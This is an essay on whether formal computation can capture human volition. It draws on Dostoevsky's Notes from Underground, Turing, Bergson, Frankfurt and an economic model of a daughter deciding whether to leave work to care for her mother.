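# Whether human volition can be fully captured by formal computation

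## What it would mean for a computation to capture a will

Volition is a person's wanting, choosing and willing. Philosophers of mind have long asked whether a formal computation, a procedure that follows fixed rules on symbols, could fully capture it, and economics, neuroscience and computer science now also bear on the question. In 1864 the narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* denied that any formula could hold all our desires. Philosophers and scientists have taken both sides since, often with different meanings of "capture" in mind. It can mean predicting a person's choices, representing her wants in a formula, simulating the process that produces them, or producing a system that itself wants.

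### One decision

A 56-year-old woman has a good job, but her mother can no longer wash or dress without help. The daughter has to decide whether to stop work and look after her. She lies awake over it for a month and then resigns.

Suppose a woman leaves her job to care for her sick mother. A colleague might have predicted this after noticing that she had stopped talking about next year's projects. An actuary who had never met the family might have done as well from the mother's diagnosis and the distance between their houses. Prediction needs only a reliable sign of what she will do, which need not be one of her reasons for doing it.

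To represent her wants is to write down what she cared about and how much. Economists do this with a utility function, a rule that gives each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers, and there is one for almost exactly this case. Skira (2012), in *Dynamic Wage and Employment Effects of Elder Parent Care*, modelled an adult daughter who chooses in each period between no work, part-time work and full-time work, and between no care, light care and intensive care. That makes nine combinations. The value of a period to her is

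u = u(ln C, ln L, CG; H, sis, CG₋₁, ℓ, ν)

where C is what she can spend, L her leisure and CG the care she gives. The worth of giving care varies with H, the parent's health, and with sis, which records whether she has a sister who might do it instead. CG₋₁ is the care she gave in the period before, which matters because starting to care has a cost of its own. Two constraints tie the terms together: every hour of work or care comes out of leisure, and her spending cannot exceed her wages plus other income. The daughter in the model looks ahead, too. She picks the combination with the best expected total over her remaining life, knowing that her mother may get worse and that an employer may not take her back.

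The last two symbols stand for what the economist cannot see. ℓ is the woman's "type", one of two, which differ in how much the women value leisure and in the wages they can expect. ν is a random amount added to the value of each option, different every time. It may stand for a promise made at a father's deathbed, a quarrel, or nothing at all. The formula is the same whether ν covers reasons that a better-informed observer could have listed or something in the choice that could not be listed, and much of the argument about volition is over which it is. The weights also come from a sample of many women, so they describe how daughters in general trade money against care, and this daughter may trade them differently.

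A simulation would have to do more than Skira's formula, which only has to rank the woman's options as she does and does not require her to carry out the calculation. It would have to reproduce what went on in her during that month, at whatever level of detail turns out to matter. That presumably includes the firing of her neurons, and possibly her hormones and her bad back.

In the remaining sense, capturing a will means producing a system that wants something on its own account. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that he would not accept that machine equals brain until a machine could, among other things, "be angry or depressed when it cannot get what it wants". Turing (1950) quoted this and replied that, on the most extreme reading, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that by the same reasoning none of us could be sure that anyone else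 thinks. This is a fair reply about what evidence could show that a machine has a mind, but it leaves open what wanting consists in, which is the part of Jefferson's complaint that matters here.

### How the senses come apart

A computation that captures a will in one sense may not capture it in the others. The colleague predicted the resignation without representing anything. Skira's formula represents reasons, but because of the term ν it gives only a probability for any one woman. Someone could accept every term in the formula and still guess wrong about this daughter.

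A computation could also simulate a will without predicting its choices. Turing considered the objection that the nervous system is continuous, so a small error about the size of one impulse may make a large difference later, while a digital computer moves in discrete steps. He replied that a digital computer could not predict exactly what value of π a differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine of the time, would give. But it could give the right sort of answer by choosing at random among values near 3.14 with suitable probabilities. A simulated daughter might likewise agonise plausibly and decide as such a woman might, but keep the job even if the real daughter would leave it.

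Turing also distinguished "rules of conduct", which are precepts that a person can know and act on, such as stopping at a red light, from "laws of behaviour", which are laws of nature as they apply to a body. People confuse the two when they say that no rule could cover human conduct. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, since even traffic lights may fail and show red and green together. But it does not follow that no laws of behaviour govern the person at the crossing, and he could think of no circumstances in which we would have searched enough to conclude that there were none. Failing to represent the daughter's wants as a list of principles would therefore not rule out simulation.

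The most disputed of these gaps is whether a simulation of wanting would itself want. A simulated storm wets nothing, but a simulated addition gives a real sum, and wanting could resemble either. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, argues that the right computation is enough for a mind. Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, answers that a computer can simulate cognition as it can simulate a comet, without producing either one. If wanting depends only on how inner states lead to one another and to action, a faithful enough simulation has it. If it also depends on what the states are made of, or on a living body that can come to harm, the simulation only describes it. Both views are consistent with a simulated daughter who resigns on the right day, so the simulation's accuracy can't show which view is correct.

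It is also possible to create a will without capturing one. Parents have a child without any formula for what the child will want. An engineer might conceivably build something that has wants, also without such a formula, and this would not capture the will of any particular person.

### Formal computation

Showing that something cannot be computed requires a strict definition of computation. Turing gave one in 1936, when he proved that no general method exists for deciding which statements of logic are derivable. To prove this, he had to define what counts as a method.

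A Turing machine, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, has a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. Its program is a finite table that specifies, for a given state and symbol, which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. For example, a machine might have two states. In state 1 it writes 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2 it writes 1, moves right and enters state 1. Started on a blank tape, it writes 0101 and so on for ever. The current state and symbol completely determine each step. Turing contrasted these automatic machines with what he called choice machines, whose next state depends on the decision of an outside operator.

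With a longer table, such a machine can add, test whether a number is prime, or run any program a present-day computer runs. Most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, which holds that Turing machines can compute anything that can be computed at all.

The definition allows unlimited tape and time, so a function can count as computable even if working it out would take more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. For the same reason, a proof that a function is *not* computable means that no larger or faster computer would help. The thesis also concerns only what a machine can compute, not how, and two machines can give the same answers by quite different steps. A program that matched every choice the daughter ever made would therefore compute the same function from circumstances to choices as she does, but it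 might not simulate her at all.

### Determined, computable, predictable

"Determined", "computable" and "predictable" mean different things, though people often treat them as one. A process is determined if its state at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that follows. It is computable if some Turing machine could take a description of its initial state and compute what follows. It is predictable by a given predictor if that predictor can work out what will happen before it happens.

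The French mathematician Laplace made it easy to confuse determinism with predictability by illustrating determinism with an intelligence that knows every force and position in the universe at one instant and can therefore predict the whole future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* concludes that, for predictors like us, the two ideas are "simply not logically connected at all". It points out that no intelligence inside a world like ours could have the computing power for Laplace's prediction, and that chaotic systems, where tiny initial differences grow large, may defeat any finite predictor even over a short period. Parts of a world without determinism, meanwhile, could be highly predictable.

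Being determined also differs from being computable. A Turing machine's table and starting tape determine whether it will ever write a 0, but Turing proved that no single machine can correctly compute the answer for every machine.

In 1999 the MIT cryptographer Ron Rivest set a puzzle that he designed to be slow to solve, though its answer is determined and computable. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) describes the scheme. The setter multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes the product n along with a number t. The solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and does the same with each new remainder until there have been t squarings. With n = 77 and t = 10, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, so the answer is 16. (With a modulus this small, the remainders soon repeat, which helps the solver. A realistic modulus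 is hundreds of digits long and gives no such help.) Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers sharing the work would finish no sooner than one.

Rivest's puzzle required about 80 trillion squarings, and he meant it to last 35 years, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after more than three years of computing on an ordinary processor. A second team with purpose-built hardware needed two months. Rivest could have computed the answer almost at once because he knew the primes. In the small example, the primes are 7 and 11, and ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024. Someone who knows the primes can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and then compute 2 to the power 4, which is 16. No one has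 published a shortcut that works without knowing the primes, but no one has proved that none exists.

So one person reached the same fixed number quickly, while another took years. The daughter's decision may be similar. It could follow from her brain and circumstances by computable steps, yet an observer might have no faster way to predict it than to work through those steps, and by then she would have resigned. Watching her past choices might not help much. Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next. Failure to predict a person is therefore weak evidence that she is not a computation, unless the failure has some cause that would defeat every predictor.

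### Freedom and the whole life

Much of the controversy comes from the fear that if a computation could capture a will, that will would not be free. It might still be free if compatibilism is true, since compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if earlier causes determine every act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) describes two arguments against this view. The first is that if the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future, the daughter could not have stayed in her job, and freedom seems to need a real alternative. The second is that if causes from before her birth were sufficient for her resignation, she is not its ultimate source.

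Hobbes and other early compatibilists replied that a person is free when she does what she wants and nothing stops her. On a common version of this account, saying that the daughter could have stayed means that she would have stayed if she had wanted to. The account fails for people who are unable to want the alternative. Suppose a girl with a deep aversion to blond dogs picks a black puppy over a blond one. She would have picked the blond one if she had wanted it, but she was unable to want it. For this reason, many later compatibilists deny that freedom or responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. A compatibilist can therefore accept that the resignation was perfectly predicted and still call it free. Unpredictability would not establish freedom either, since a coin toss is hard to predict but involves no choice by the coin.

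The whole-life view holds that a person's will expresses the whole of a life, including body, history and impulses as well as reason, and that no account of it as information processing can be complete. The first claim is easier to accept than the second. The daughter's decision may well draw on everything that has happened to her. That would make any adequate formula enormous and any simulation very demanding, but size alone would not put either beyond a machine with an unlimited tape. To support the second claim, the whole-life view must show that some part of a life enters into willing and cannot be represented in symbols. It must also specify which kind of capture this part prevents, because a will that no formula describes could still be entirely predictable to an old friend.

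The evidence on these matters is of very different kinds, and most of it bears on only one or two of the four senses.

| Kind of evidence | Sense of capture it can bear on |
|---|---|
| Fiction | Representing wants, and predicting a person who resents it |
| Philosophical argument about acts and persons | Representing wants; simulating the process; producing a system that wants |
| Biology and clinical cases | Simulating the process, by showing what a simulation must include; producing a system that wants |
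| Theorems about prediction and computability | Predicting choices; simulating the process |
| Theorems about putting wants on a single scale | Representing wants |
| Attempts to define or infer a person's wishes | Representing wants |
| Experiments on people whose choices others predict | Predicting choices |
| Models trained on records of human choices | Predicting choices; representing wants, if the model's terms match people's reasons |
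| Observation of AI systems | Producing a system that wants, so far as behaviour and inner workings can show it |

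## The argument in fiction: Dostoevsky's formula for all desires

The best-known statement of the whole-life view is in a work of fiction, Fyodor Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, which he published in 1864 in a magazine he and his brother had founded. In Constance Garnett's translation (put online by Project Gutenberg in 1996 as *Notes from the Underground*), the narrator is a retired official of forty who lives on a small legacy in a "wretched, horrid" room on the outskirts of St Petersburg. In Part I he argues with an audience of imaginary "gentlemen", and in Part II he recalls the humiliations of his twenties. He discusses formulas in three short chapters of Part I, VII to IX, where he runs together at least four separate arguments that differ a good deal in strength.

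### What the narrator is attacking

Dostoevsky's main opponent was Nikolay Chernyshevsky, a radical writer whom he never names. Chernyshevsky's theory, rational egoism, held that people always pursue their own advantage and will do good once they see where that advantage truly lies. In *The Anthropological Principle in Philosophy* (1860), he claimed that the moral sciences were adopting the counting, weighing and measuring of the exact sciences. He argued that when a man says he did something because he wanted to, the "wanting" is only an impression that accompanies the real causes, and that everyone does whatever gives him the most pleasure. In his example, a man who spends weeks at a sick friend's bedside gives up his time and freedom to his own feeling of friendship, because ignoring it would hurt him more. Chernyshevsky would presumably have said the same of the daughter who resigns to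 look after her mother. He also thought that ending hunger would remove at least nine tenths of what is bad in society.

He put the theory into a novel, *What Is to Be Done?* (1863), which he wrote in prison. Its heroes rescue women from prostitution and forced marriages while insisting that they act only from self-interest. Farrell (2023), in *Fyodor Dostoevsky and the Ungrateful Biped*, quotes one hero's advice: "Be honorable, that is, calculate carefully". The heroine dreams of a future society and of the Crystal Palace, the glass and iron hall of London's Great Exhibition. Dostoevsky's narrator mocks it as the "Palace of Crystal".

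The narrator also attacks the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who hoped to make history a science by finding statistical laws in it. He names Buckle only for the claim that civilisation makes people gentler, and answers it by citing Napoleon, the American Civil War and the fighting over Schleswig-Holstein. But he also complains that his opponents have taken their whole list of human advantages from statistical averages and economists' formulas. He could have added that an average doesn't predict what a particular person will do. The number of thefts in a city may hardly change from year to year, but the police can't use it to work out who will steal.

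Dostoevsky's underground man fears that scientists will one day tabulate all human actions "like tables of logarithms up to 108,000". Engineers used to look up logarithms in printed tables instead of calculating them, and a table of actions would let anyone look up what a person was going to do. He also imagines "a formula for all our desires and caprices", which would explain what desires depend on, how they develop and what they aim at. He treats the two as one thing, although the table would predict choices and the formula would represent wants.

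### The advantage missing from the list

In chapter VII the narrator says that statisticians and "lovers of humanity" always leave something out when they add up what is good for people. Their list contains prosperity, wealth, freedom and peace, but omits "one's own free unfettered choice", including the choice of something stupid or harmful. He must mean something other than political liberty, since freedom is already on the list. The narrator thinks almost every man values this choice more than everything on the list combined. He says it can't simply be added because it "breaks down all our classifications".

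As evidence he offers the whole of history, in which men have supposedly acted against their own interests knowingly. Most of his examples do not show this. Those who fought in Napoleon's wars may have expected to gain from them, or had no choice. Stewart (2016), in *Dostoevsky and the Novel as Philosophy*, gives better examples: smokers who accept the medical evidence and go on smoking, and people who put themselves in danger for someone they love. Stewart concludes that nobody can explain such behaviour in terms of utility. That goes too far, because a utility function ranks whatever a person cares about and does not have to be selfish. Skira's utility function, for example, includes a term for the care a daughter gives.

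Independence looks harder to fit into a formula, but Chernyshevsky had already tried. He wrote that believers in free will like to point out that a man getting out of bed can put out whichever foot he wants. Chernyshevsky answered that the man normally puts out the foot that suits the way he is lying. If he puts out the left just to show that he can, the thought of showing independence has outweighed his physical convenience, and that thought had its own cause, perhaps a remark in conversation or the memory of an old dispute. Independence would then be one more cause, with a certain strength. Dostoevsky's narrator anticipates the objection ("Yes, but it's advantage all the same"). He replies that he is not playing on words, and that this advantage matters because it upsets every classification and every system built for mankind's benefit.

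An example with invented numbers shows what happens when someone adds independence to the list. The narrator imagines people with nothing to do but sleep, eat cakes and have children, who would risk the cakes to do something absurd. Suppose one such man values the cakes at 10 and the absurd act at 3. Planners announce which of the two they recommend, and he values going against their recommendation at 9.

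| What the planners recommend | Cakes | Folly | What he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 3 | Cakes |
| Cakes | 10 | 3 + 9 = 12 | Folly |
| Folly | 10 + 9 = 19 | 3 | Cakes |

Without a recommendation, he eats the cakes. If the planners recommend cakes, folly scores 12 and cakes score 10, and if they recommend folly, cakes score 19 and folly scores 3. The planners therefore cannot make a recommendation that he will follow.

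An observer who keeps quiet avoids this trouble and can write down the three rows correctly every time. The short formula behind them gives each option its ordinary worth, plus 9 if the planners have recommended the other one. The narrator is right that independence can't be listed as prosperity is, with a fixed amount attached to a fixed sort of thing, because it attaches to folly one day and cakes the next, depending on what people have told him. But a formula can take account of what people have told him. He might object that this formula gives him something new to defy. It does if someone reads it to him, but the reading is then another announcement, and the same rule covers it.

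Cakes are worth 7 more to him than folly, so he will refuse them only if defiance is worth more than 7. The narrator avoids this difficulty by declaring that independence outweighs everything, but how much a given person values it is a question of fact. Even a man who values it at 9 is easier to manage than he may think, because planners can get him to eat the cakes just by recommending folly.

So the argument still allows a silent observer to predict the man and represent his wants. But it damages Chernyshevsky's programme, which depended on telling people where their advantage lay so that they would act on it. A sufficiently defiant reader will falsify any handbook that tells him what he is going to do. Logicians have since worked out how far this holds for predictions in general. The argument also creates a problem for rational egoism. If Chernyshevsky counts defiance as an advantage,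 he can still say that everyone pursues advantage, but he can no longer expect people who see theirs clearly to be good to one another. If he also counts whatever a man does as an advantage to him, simply because he did it, the theory rules out no act and so predicts none.

### Handing a person the formula

Early in chapter VIII, the narrator says that if anyone found a real mathematical formula for our desires, man would probably, indeed certainly, "cease to feel desire". He thinks that nobody would want to choose by rule, and that a man without desires would be no better than a stop in an organ.

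Everyday experience mostly counts against the idea that learning the cause of a desire removes it. People who know that they are hungry because they missed breakfast still want lunch. Learning the cause may remove a desire that rested on a mistake, as when someone wants a medicine and finds out that it does nothing. The narrator's imaginary gentlemen think all caprice is like this. They believe we choose nonsense because we misjudge our advantage, and that reasoning will replace desire when science has worked everything out on paper. But the narrator rejects their account of caprice, so he is not entitled to their conclusion.

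When he talks of choosing by rule, he also confuses what Turing later called rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A formula for all desires would be a law of behaviour, so nobody would have to choose by it.

Part of the worry remains if people can read predictions about themselves, like the gentlemen's learned man who could calculate his whole life thirty years ahead. If the daughter had read in a reliable table that she was going to resign, she could hardly have lain awake for a month over whether to do it, because a person can't deliberate about a question she regards as settled. She could still have wanted her mother to be looked after, so she would have lost the deliberation but kept the desire. If that month of deliberation was part of what led her to resign, removing it might have made the table wrong, so its compilers would have to allow for the effect of showing it to her. Neither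 problem would arise if she never saw the table.

### Reason and the rest of a life

The whole-life view takes its name from a passage a little further on. The narrator says that reason satisfies only the rational side of a person, "while will is a manifestation of the whole life", including impulses. He puts his capacity for reasoning at one twentieth of his capacity for life, and says that human nature acts as a whole, consciously or not.

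This description is plausible, and it is a good objection to Chernyshevsky's heroes, who claim to calculate their way to every noble deed. A woman who wrote down only her considered reasons would leave out much of what moves her, some of it unknown to her. But the narrator then wrongly assumes that because a formula is a product of reason, it can capture only the reasoning part of us. Seismologists use reason to study earthquakes, which do not reason. A formula for the strength of a man's temper after a sleepless night would describe an impulse. The narrator's own imaginary formula covered caprices as well as desires.

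Chernyshevsky agreed with the narrator about wholeness. In his essay, he insisted that a human being has one nature, not two. Physiologists study breathing, nutrition, movement and sensation separately for convenience, he wrote, but in the living body these form "one indivisible whole". Unlike the narrator, he concluded from this that the methods that had worked for digestion would also work for the will. Two people can therefore agree that the will expresses a whole life and still disagree about whether anyone could compute it. Settling the matter would require knowing what the parts of a life are like and how they combine, but here the narrator offers only a contrast between living and "extracting square roots".

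Dostoevsky's narrator says there may be things reason will never learn. That would limit what people can find out about the will, but the will could still be computable. He also insists that human nature "lives" even when it goes wrong. This bears more on whether a machine could want anything, since a machine that extracts square roots is not obviously alive. But he gives no reason why wanting should require life.

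### The piano key that objects

At the end of the chapter, the narrator makes his most famous argument. He says that even if a man really were a piano key, and science and mathematics proved it to him, he would do something perverse "simply to gain his point". If he had no other means, he would contrive destruction and chaos, or curse the world. If someone had calculated the chaos and the curses too, he would go mad on purpose to be rid of reason.

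None of this refutes the proof. The narrator has allowed that the man may be a piano key, and if he is one, his outburst is as determined as everything else he does. Seeing the proof causes it, much as a remark in conversation sets off Chernyshevsky's man with the left foot. A complete table would also include his going mad, and a man who goes mad to win an argument is acting on a reason until he succeeds. The narrator half admits the weakness when he says that by cursing, the man may "convince himself that he is a man and not a piano-key", since people can convince themselves of what is false. Stewart likewise observes that the narrator does not show scientific materialism to be wrong, only that people could never accept it.

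Even this more modest claim fits badly with what the narrator said a few pages earlier, that discovering the formula would extinguish desire. Now he says it would provoke a desire strong enough to wreck the world. Perhaps some people would stop wanting anything and others would rage, but then neither reaction is the general truth about man that he takes it for. Psychologists have since tested how people respond when someone predicts their choices.

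Part II further weakens the narrator's case. Young, in *Russian thought lecture 5*, argues that the narrator's perverse acts become a kind of necessity. He insists on joining a dinner for a former schoolfellow he despises, then paces the room from eight until eleven, stamping his boots to show the others that he can get along without them. Later Liza, a young prostitute he has lectured and humiliated, offers him tenderness and a way out of his isolation, and he gives her a five-rouble note. By then a reader can predict such a response. Young takes this pattern to show that the narrator is not free. A compatibilist need not agree, but the narrator had made his freedom depend on escaping calculation, so he is not free by his own standard.

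The argument is stronger as a political warning. Dostoevsky had spent four years in a Siberian prison camp after his arrest with a radical discussion circle. Young traces his concern with freedom to the convicts he met there, who did things that were certain to be punished to show that they still had a will of their own. If someone tries to run other people's lives by a published calculation, some of those people will probably defy it. This is a serious objection to the Crystal Palace, even if a scientist had predicted every act of defiance.

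### How far to trust the narrator

The narrator who makes these arguments admits to lying. In chapter I he says that he used to be a spiteful official, then says that he lied about this out of spite. In chapter IX he claims to be joking. In chapter XI he swears that he does not believe a word he has written, then says that perhaps he does, but suspects himself of "lying like a cobbler". He also invented the gentlemen and everything they say, so they never press the point about the left foot.

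The Underground Man is a liar, but readers can judge some of his arguments without trusting him. They can check for themselves whether independence fits on a list of advantages, or whether a formula must leave out whatever is not reason. His claims that people would stop desiring, or would go mad to spite a proof, are reports about human nature, so his reliability matters more. He personally guarantees the second claim ("I answer for it"), but this adds little support given his dishonesty.

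Critics have long disagreed about how far Dostoevsky agreed with his narrator. Scanlan sets out the dispute in *The Case against Rational Egoism in Dostoevsky's Notes from Underground* (1999). Robert L. Jackson describes the narrator as conceding at one point that the rationalists have reason on their side and that he can only negate reason irrationally. Joseph Frank, Dostoevsky's biographer, reads the whole work as satire, in which the narrator accepts Chernyshevsky's determinism with his intellect but revolts against it with his feelings, and Dostoevsky is deliberately showing what becomes of a person who believes such a doctrine. Farrell holds that the arguments against utopia are Dostoevsky's own, even though the narrator is a strange spokesman for them. Frank's reading fits the passage about the piano key very well, since the man there grants the proof and rebels anyway. It fits the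 complaint about the missing advantage less well, because that complaint is a real criticism of the theory whether or not the person making it is in torment.

In chapter X, which survives only in censored form, the narrator refuses to call a hen-house a palace just because it keeps off the rain, and he asks his opponents to show him a better ideal. He would gladly lose his tongue if he could also lose all desire to stick it out. So he does not think caprice is the best thing there is. Farrell quotes a letter of March 1864 in which Dostoevsky complained to his brother that the "swinish censors" had passed the mockery and the blasphemy but prohibited the part where he deduced from it all "the need for faith and Christ". Dostoevsky never restored the passage, which is now lost. Farrell looks for clues to its meaning in *Winter Notes on Summer Impressions*, an account of travels in Western Europe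 where Dostoevsky describes the highest development of a personality as sacrificing oneself for everyone, freely and in full awareness. Young warns against making too much of the missing lines, since Dostoevsky wrote the rest of the book knowing they had been cut.

If that is what Dostoevsky meant, his objection to the formula was more about self-sacrifice than about caprice. He and Chernyshevsky could both admire the man at his friend's bedside. Chernyshevsky explains that the man has chosen the greater pleasure. Dostoevsky would presumably answer that someone who gives himself up because he gains by it has not given himself up. They would disagree about how to represent what the man wants, but both could predict that he will be there again tomorrow.

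### What a novel can establish

Rational egoism claimed that nobody knowingly acts against his own advantage, so one real exception would refute it. The underground man is not a real exception, because Dostoevsky made him up. But a novelist can describe a motive so well that readers recognise it in themselves. Most people can remember turning down something sensible because somebody told them how sensible it was. Their recognition is evidence about themselves, and it supports the claim that people can want to choose for the sake of choosing, a desire that a list of comforts leaves out. A novelist can also set one invented character against another. In a passage quoted in *Ingratitude and the Underground*, Scanlan argues that Dostoevsky answered the champions of egoism with a believable and morally repugnant egoist. Readers who know both characters can ask which one a life of pure self-interest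 would be more likely to produce.

The novel cannot establish that all wills are like its narrator's. He generalizes from "I" to "man" without argument. When he imagines a critic telling him to speak for himself, he replies that he has only carried to its conclusion what others dared to take halfway. Stewart thinks this can be read either as the grim truth about everyone or as a case study of one man whose conscience has become disoriented. Young doubts that the narrator is typical, since someone so isolated may not understand ordinary people. In his prefatory note, Dostoevsky claims only that such people must exist in the Russia of his day.

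Readers of *What Is to Be Done?* provide some evidence on the other side. According to an account that Farrell quotes, young Russians set up sewing workshops, bookbinding shops and communes modeled on the book, and entered into sham marriages to free daughters from their families. Chernyshevsky had in effect published a recommendation, and they followed it enthusiastically. But the authorities had banned the book, so defiance may also have motivated some of them.

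## The argument in philosophy: acts that express a whole person

Dostoevsky's narrator asserted that will expresses the whole of a life, but he never explained how. Twenty-five years later, the French philosopher Henri Bergson tried to explain it in *Time and Free Will* (1889). He argued that a person acts freely when an act comes from her whole personality, and that nobody could foresee such an act with certainty. In the 1970s Charles Taylor and Hubert Dreyfus defended related views. Taylor started from how people judge their own desires, and Dreyfus from how they find out what they need. These arguments are harder to dismiss than the narrator's because they don't depend on anyone being perverse.

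### Feelings that contain a whole person

Bergson was arguing against John Stuart Mill and others who treated the mind as a collection of separate states, the strongest of which decides what a person does. On Mill's account, a man refrains from a crime because his aversion to doing wrong is stronger than the temptation. Bergson thinks this confuses feelings with the words for them. When he smells a rose, memories of childhood come back to him. A follower of Mill would say that the scent is the same for everyone and that Bergson associates it with certain memories. Bergson replies that he breathes the memories in with the scent, and that "the same scent" is only what remains after we remove everything personal. Similarly, he thinks each of us loves and hates in our own way, shaped by everything else in us, and the word "love" refers only to what one person's love has in common with another's.

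Bergson uses this to define a free act as one that expresses the whole person and resembles her as a work resembles the artist. If the daughter's love for her mother contains her whole personality, then saying that love made her resign to look after her mother only means that she made herself resign. Bergson thought it meaningless to ask whether she could have done otherwise. People who ask this imagine her standing at a fork in a road, but they can draw the fork only after she has decided. While she hesitates, she and the feelings she is weighing keep changing, until the act drops from her "like an over-ripe fruit".

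Bergson thought people rarely act like this. When the clock strikes his usual hour, he gets up as a "conscious automaton", and he accepted that Mill's theory fits most of our daily actions. People may give up their freedom even in serious matters. When trusted friends all advise the same step, their opinions can form a crust over a person's own feelings, while she believes she is choosing for herself. Sometimes the crust bursts at the last minute and she acts against every reason she had listed. So nobody could tell from the daughter's letter of resignation alone whether she had acted freely, because her doctor and her brother might have talked her into it.

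### Peter and Paul

Bergson accepts that we can often say what a friend will probably do, but he regards this as a judgement about the friend's character up to now. Determinists make the stronger claim that anyone who knew all the antecedents of an act could predict it with certainty. To test this claim, Bergson imagines Peter, who faces a serious decision, and Paul, a philosopher who may live centuries earlier but knows all the conditions under which Peter will act.

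1. To know what Peter will do, Paul must know how much each of Peter's feelings counts, as well as which feelings he has.
2. Paul can learn this in only two ways. He can have the feelings himself, or he can form an idea of them and attach some measure of importance to each.
3. Nobody can say how important a feeling was to a decision without knowing what the decision was. Any such measure therefore presupposes the act that Paul is trying to foresee.
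4. Paul must therefore have the feelings himself. He can't leave out any event, because he doesn't yet know which ones matter, and he can't shorten the process even by a second, because feelings build up as they last.
5. If Paul goes through everything that Peter goes through, in the same order, in the same body and the same surroundings, then he is Peter.

Paul began as a spectator and has become "an actor who plays Peter's part in advance". By the time he has all the information he needs, he has reached the moment of decision, so nothing is left to foresee.

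Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, so Bergson has to explain why Peter's choice can't be predicted in the same way. If everything in the universe moved twice as fast, the astronomers' equations would still hold, because they relate movements to one another and don't include how long an interval feels. This is why an astronomer can calculate centuries of movement in a few seconds. But Bergson says that a feeling that lasted half as many days would be a different feeling, because it would lack thousands of the impressions that gradually enriched it. The daughter's month of lying awake would likewise be a different experience if it were compressed into a week.

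The weakest step is the claim that importance shows only in the result. If the daughter has already turned down two promotions to stay near her mother, a friend has some evidence, before she resigns, of how much her mother matters to her. Bergson answers that a deep feeling never occurs twice, since the second time it carries the memory of the first. He is probably right, but prediction doesn't require exact repetition. Astronomers can calculate tomorrow's arrangement of the planets even if tonight's never recurs, because the laws of motion cover arrangements that occur only once.

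Bergson's story about speed also has a gap. He assumes that a conscious person would notice the shorter day, which she could do only if her consciousness had not sped up with everything else. If her brain and everything she felt had sped up too, she would have had as many impressions between sunrise and sunset as before. A simulated Peter on a fast computer would be in the same position, since a full month would pass by his own clock while less time passed by the programmer's.

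Paul also does not have to become Peter, even if he has to go through all the same states. Two performances of a sonata can match note for note and still be separate performances, and one can end before the other begins. If Paul goes through the last of these states on Tuesday and Peter decides on Friday, Paul knows enough to predict Peter's decision. He would still need to know in advance everything that was going to happen to Peter, which is a lot to require, but Bergson has granted him that knowledge.

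Bergson may still have been partly right, because Paul, like someone solving Rivest's puzzle without the primes, may have no quicker method than going through every step. For Paul, that means simulating Peter in full. Computer scientists call a process with no shortcut computationally irreducible.

### Computing something that depends on everything

A calculation might still produce an act that depends on the whole of a life, though Bergson's argument gets much of its appeal from the thought that none could. To show this with a small example, we can write the events of a very short life as digits and keep a running digit that starts at 1. At each event, we cube the running digit, add the event's digit, and keep only the last digit of the result. If the events are 2, 6 and 4, the running digit goes from 1 to 3 (1 + 2), then to 3 again (27 + 6 = 33), and then to 1 (27 + 4 = 31).

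| Events in order | Running digit after each event | Final digit |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 4 | 3, 3, 1 | 1 |
| 3, 6, 4 | 4, 0, 4 | 4 |
| 6, 2, 4 | 7, 5, 9 | 9 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 3, 7, 3 | 3 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 |

Changing any single event always changes the final digit, because no two digits have cubes with the same last digit. Swapping the first two events in the top row changes it too. How much an event matters also depends on the other events. Raising the first event from 2 to 3 changes the result from 1 to 4 if 6 and 4 follow, but from 3 to 4 if two zeros follow. Bergson said much the same about feelings, but the calculation here is simple enough for a child to do.

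The example doesn't prove that Peter's decision is computable, because it assumes that the events of a life can be written as digits. Bergson denied this. He held that symbols can represent a decision once someone has made it, but not the making of it. But his view puts Peter's *behaviour* beyond calculation only if something in the making affects what Peter does without appearing in any description of his brain and body. Bergson conceded that if the conservation of energy, as the physics of his time understood it, applied throughout the nervous system, our movements would be determined and an outside observer could not tell us from automata. So he suggested that physiologists might one day find a new kind of energy in the nerves, "rebelling against calculation", but they have not found one.

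### Wanting to want

A less drastic way to repair the picture of the mind as a contest between desires is to add a second level. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt did this in 1971 in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, which Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving for the drug in order to understand it, but has no wish to take the drug. Frankfurt calls the desire that moves someone to act that person's will. Someone who wants a particular desire to be his will has a second-order volition.

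He then compares three addicts, all equally unable to resist the drug.

| Addict | Desire that moves him | Desire he wants to be moved by |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | To take the drug | To refrain |
| Wanton | To take the drug | None |
| Willing | To take the drug | To take the drug |

The wanton addict may reason well about how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt thinks all non-human animals and very young children are wantons, and that only a being with second-order volitions is a person. The unwilling addict takes the drug against his will, although doing so satisfies one of his own desires. The willing addict takes it freely, although he could not have stopped. Frankfurt says his account is neutral on determinism, so a compatibilist can accept it.

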